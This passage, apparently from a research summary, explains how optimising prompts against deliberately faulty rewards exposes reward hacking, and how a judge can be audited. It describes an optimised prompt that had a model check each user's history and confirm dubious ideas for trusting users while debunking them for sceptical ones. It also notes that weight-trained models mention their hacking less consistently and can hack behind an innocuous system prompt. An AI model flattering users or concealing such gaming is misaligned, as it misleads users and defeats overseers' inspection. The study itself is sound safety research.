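People can read a prompt but not a model's weights. However, the text of a judge prompt only partly shows what is rewarded, because the judge may not follow it. In MPO's collapsed run, the rubric limited very short essays to 2 points, but the judge gave 4 or 5 to responses that were only a title.

A prompt optimised to earn a high reward can be more revealing. Researchers used GEPA on three tasks with deliberately faulty rewards, keeping the model's weights fixed. In one task, simulated users asked about dubious ideas, and the reward was higher for agreeing with users who had previously trusted the model's advice. The optimised prompt told the model to check the user's history, then confirm the idea for trusting users and debunk it for sceptical ones.

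Across the three tasks, most optimised prompts that caused frequent hacking openly described the hacking strategy. Models that learned to hack at similar rates through reinforcement learning mentioned the strategy less consistently in their written reasoning. When a language model removed the hacking instructions from the prompts, hacking decreased and performance on the intended task generally improved.

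The method has several limitations. If a model already hacks without instructions, the prompts found by the search need not mention the hack. Some edited prompts still caused hacking because harmless-looking wording remained. In two of the three tasks, no prompt matched the reward reached by reinforcement learning, so the prompts may have missed some strategies that training can find.

The fixed weights also made the prompts easier to interpret, since anything the search found had to appear in the text. In a method such as E-SPL, training could change the policy's weights so that it hacks while its system prompt stays reasonable, so reading the prompt would not be enough to show that the policy was safe to use.

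A developer could instead use a separate search to inspect the judge. The developer would freeze the current judge prompt and one policy checkpoint, then use GEPA to search for the policy instruction that earns the highest score. If that instruction was to open every essay with a rhetorical question, the developer would know that the judge overrates such openings and could correct the judge prompt before the policy learned the habit. The developer would need to use a checkpoint that did not already have the habit and repeat the search after each change to the judge prompt.
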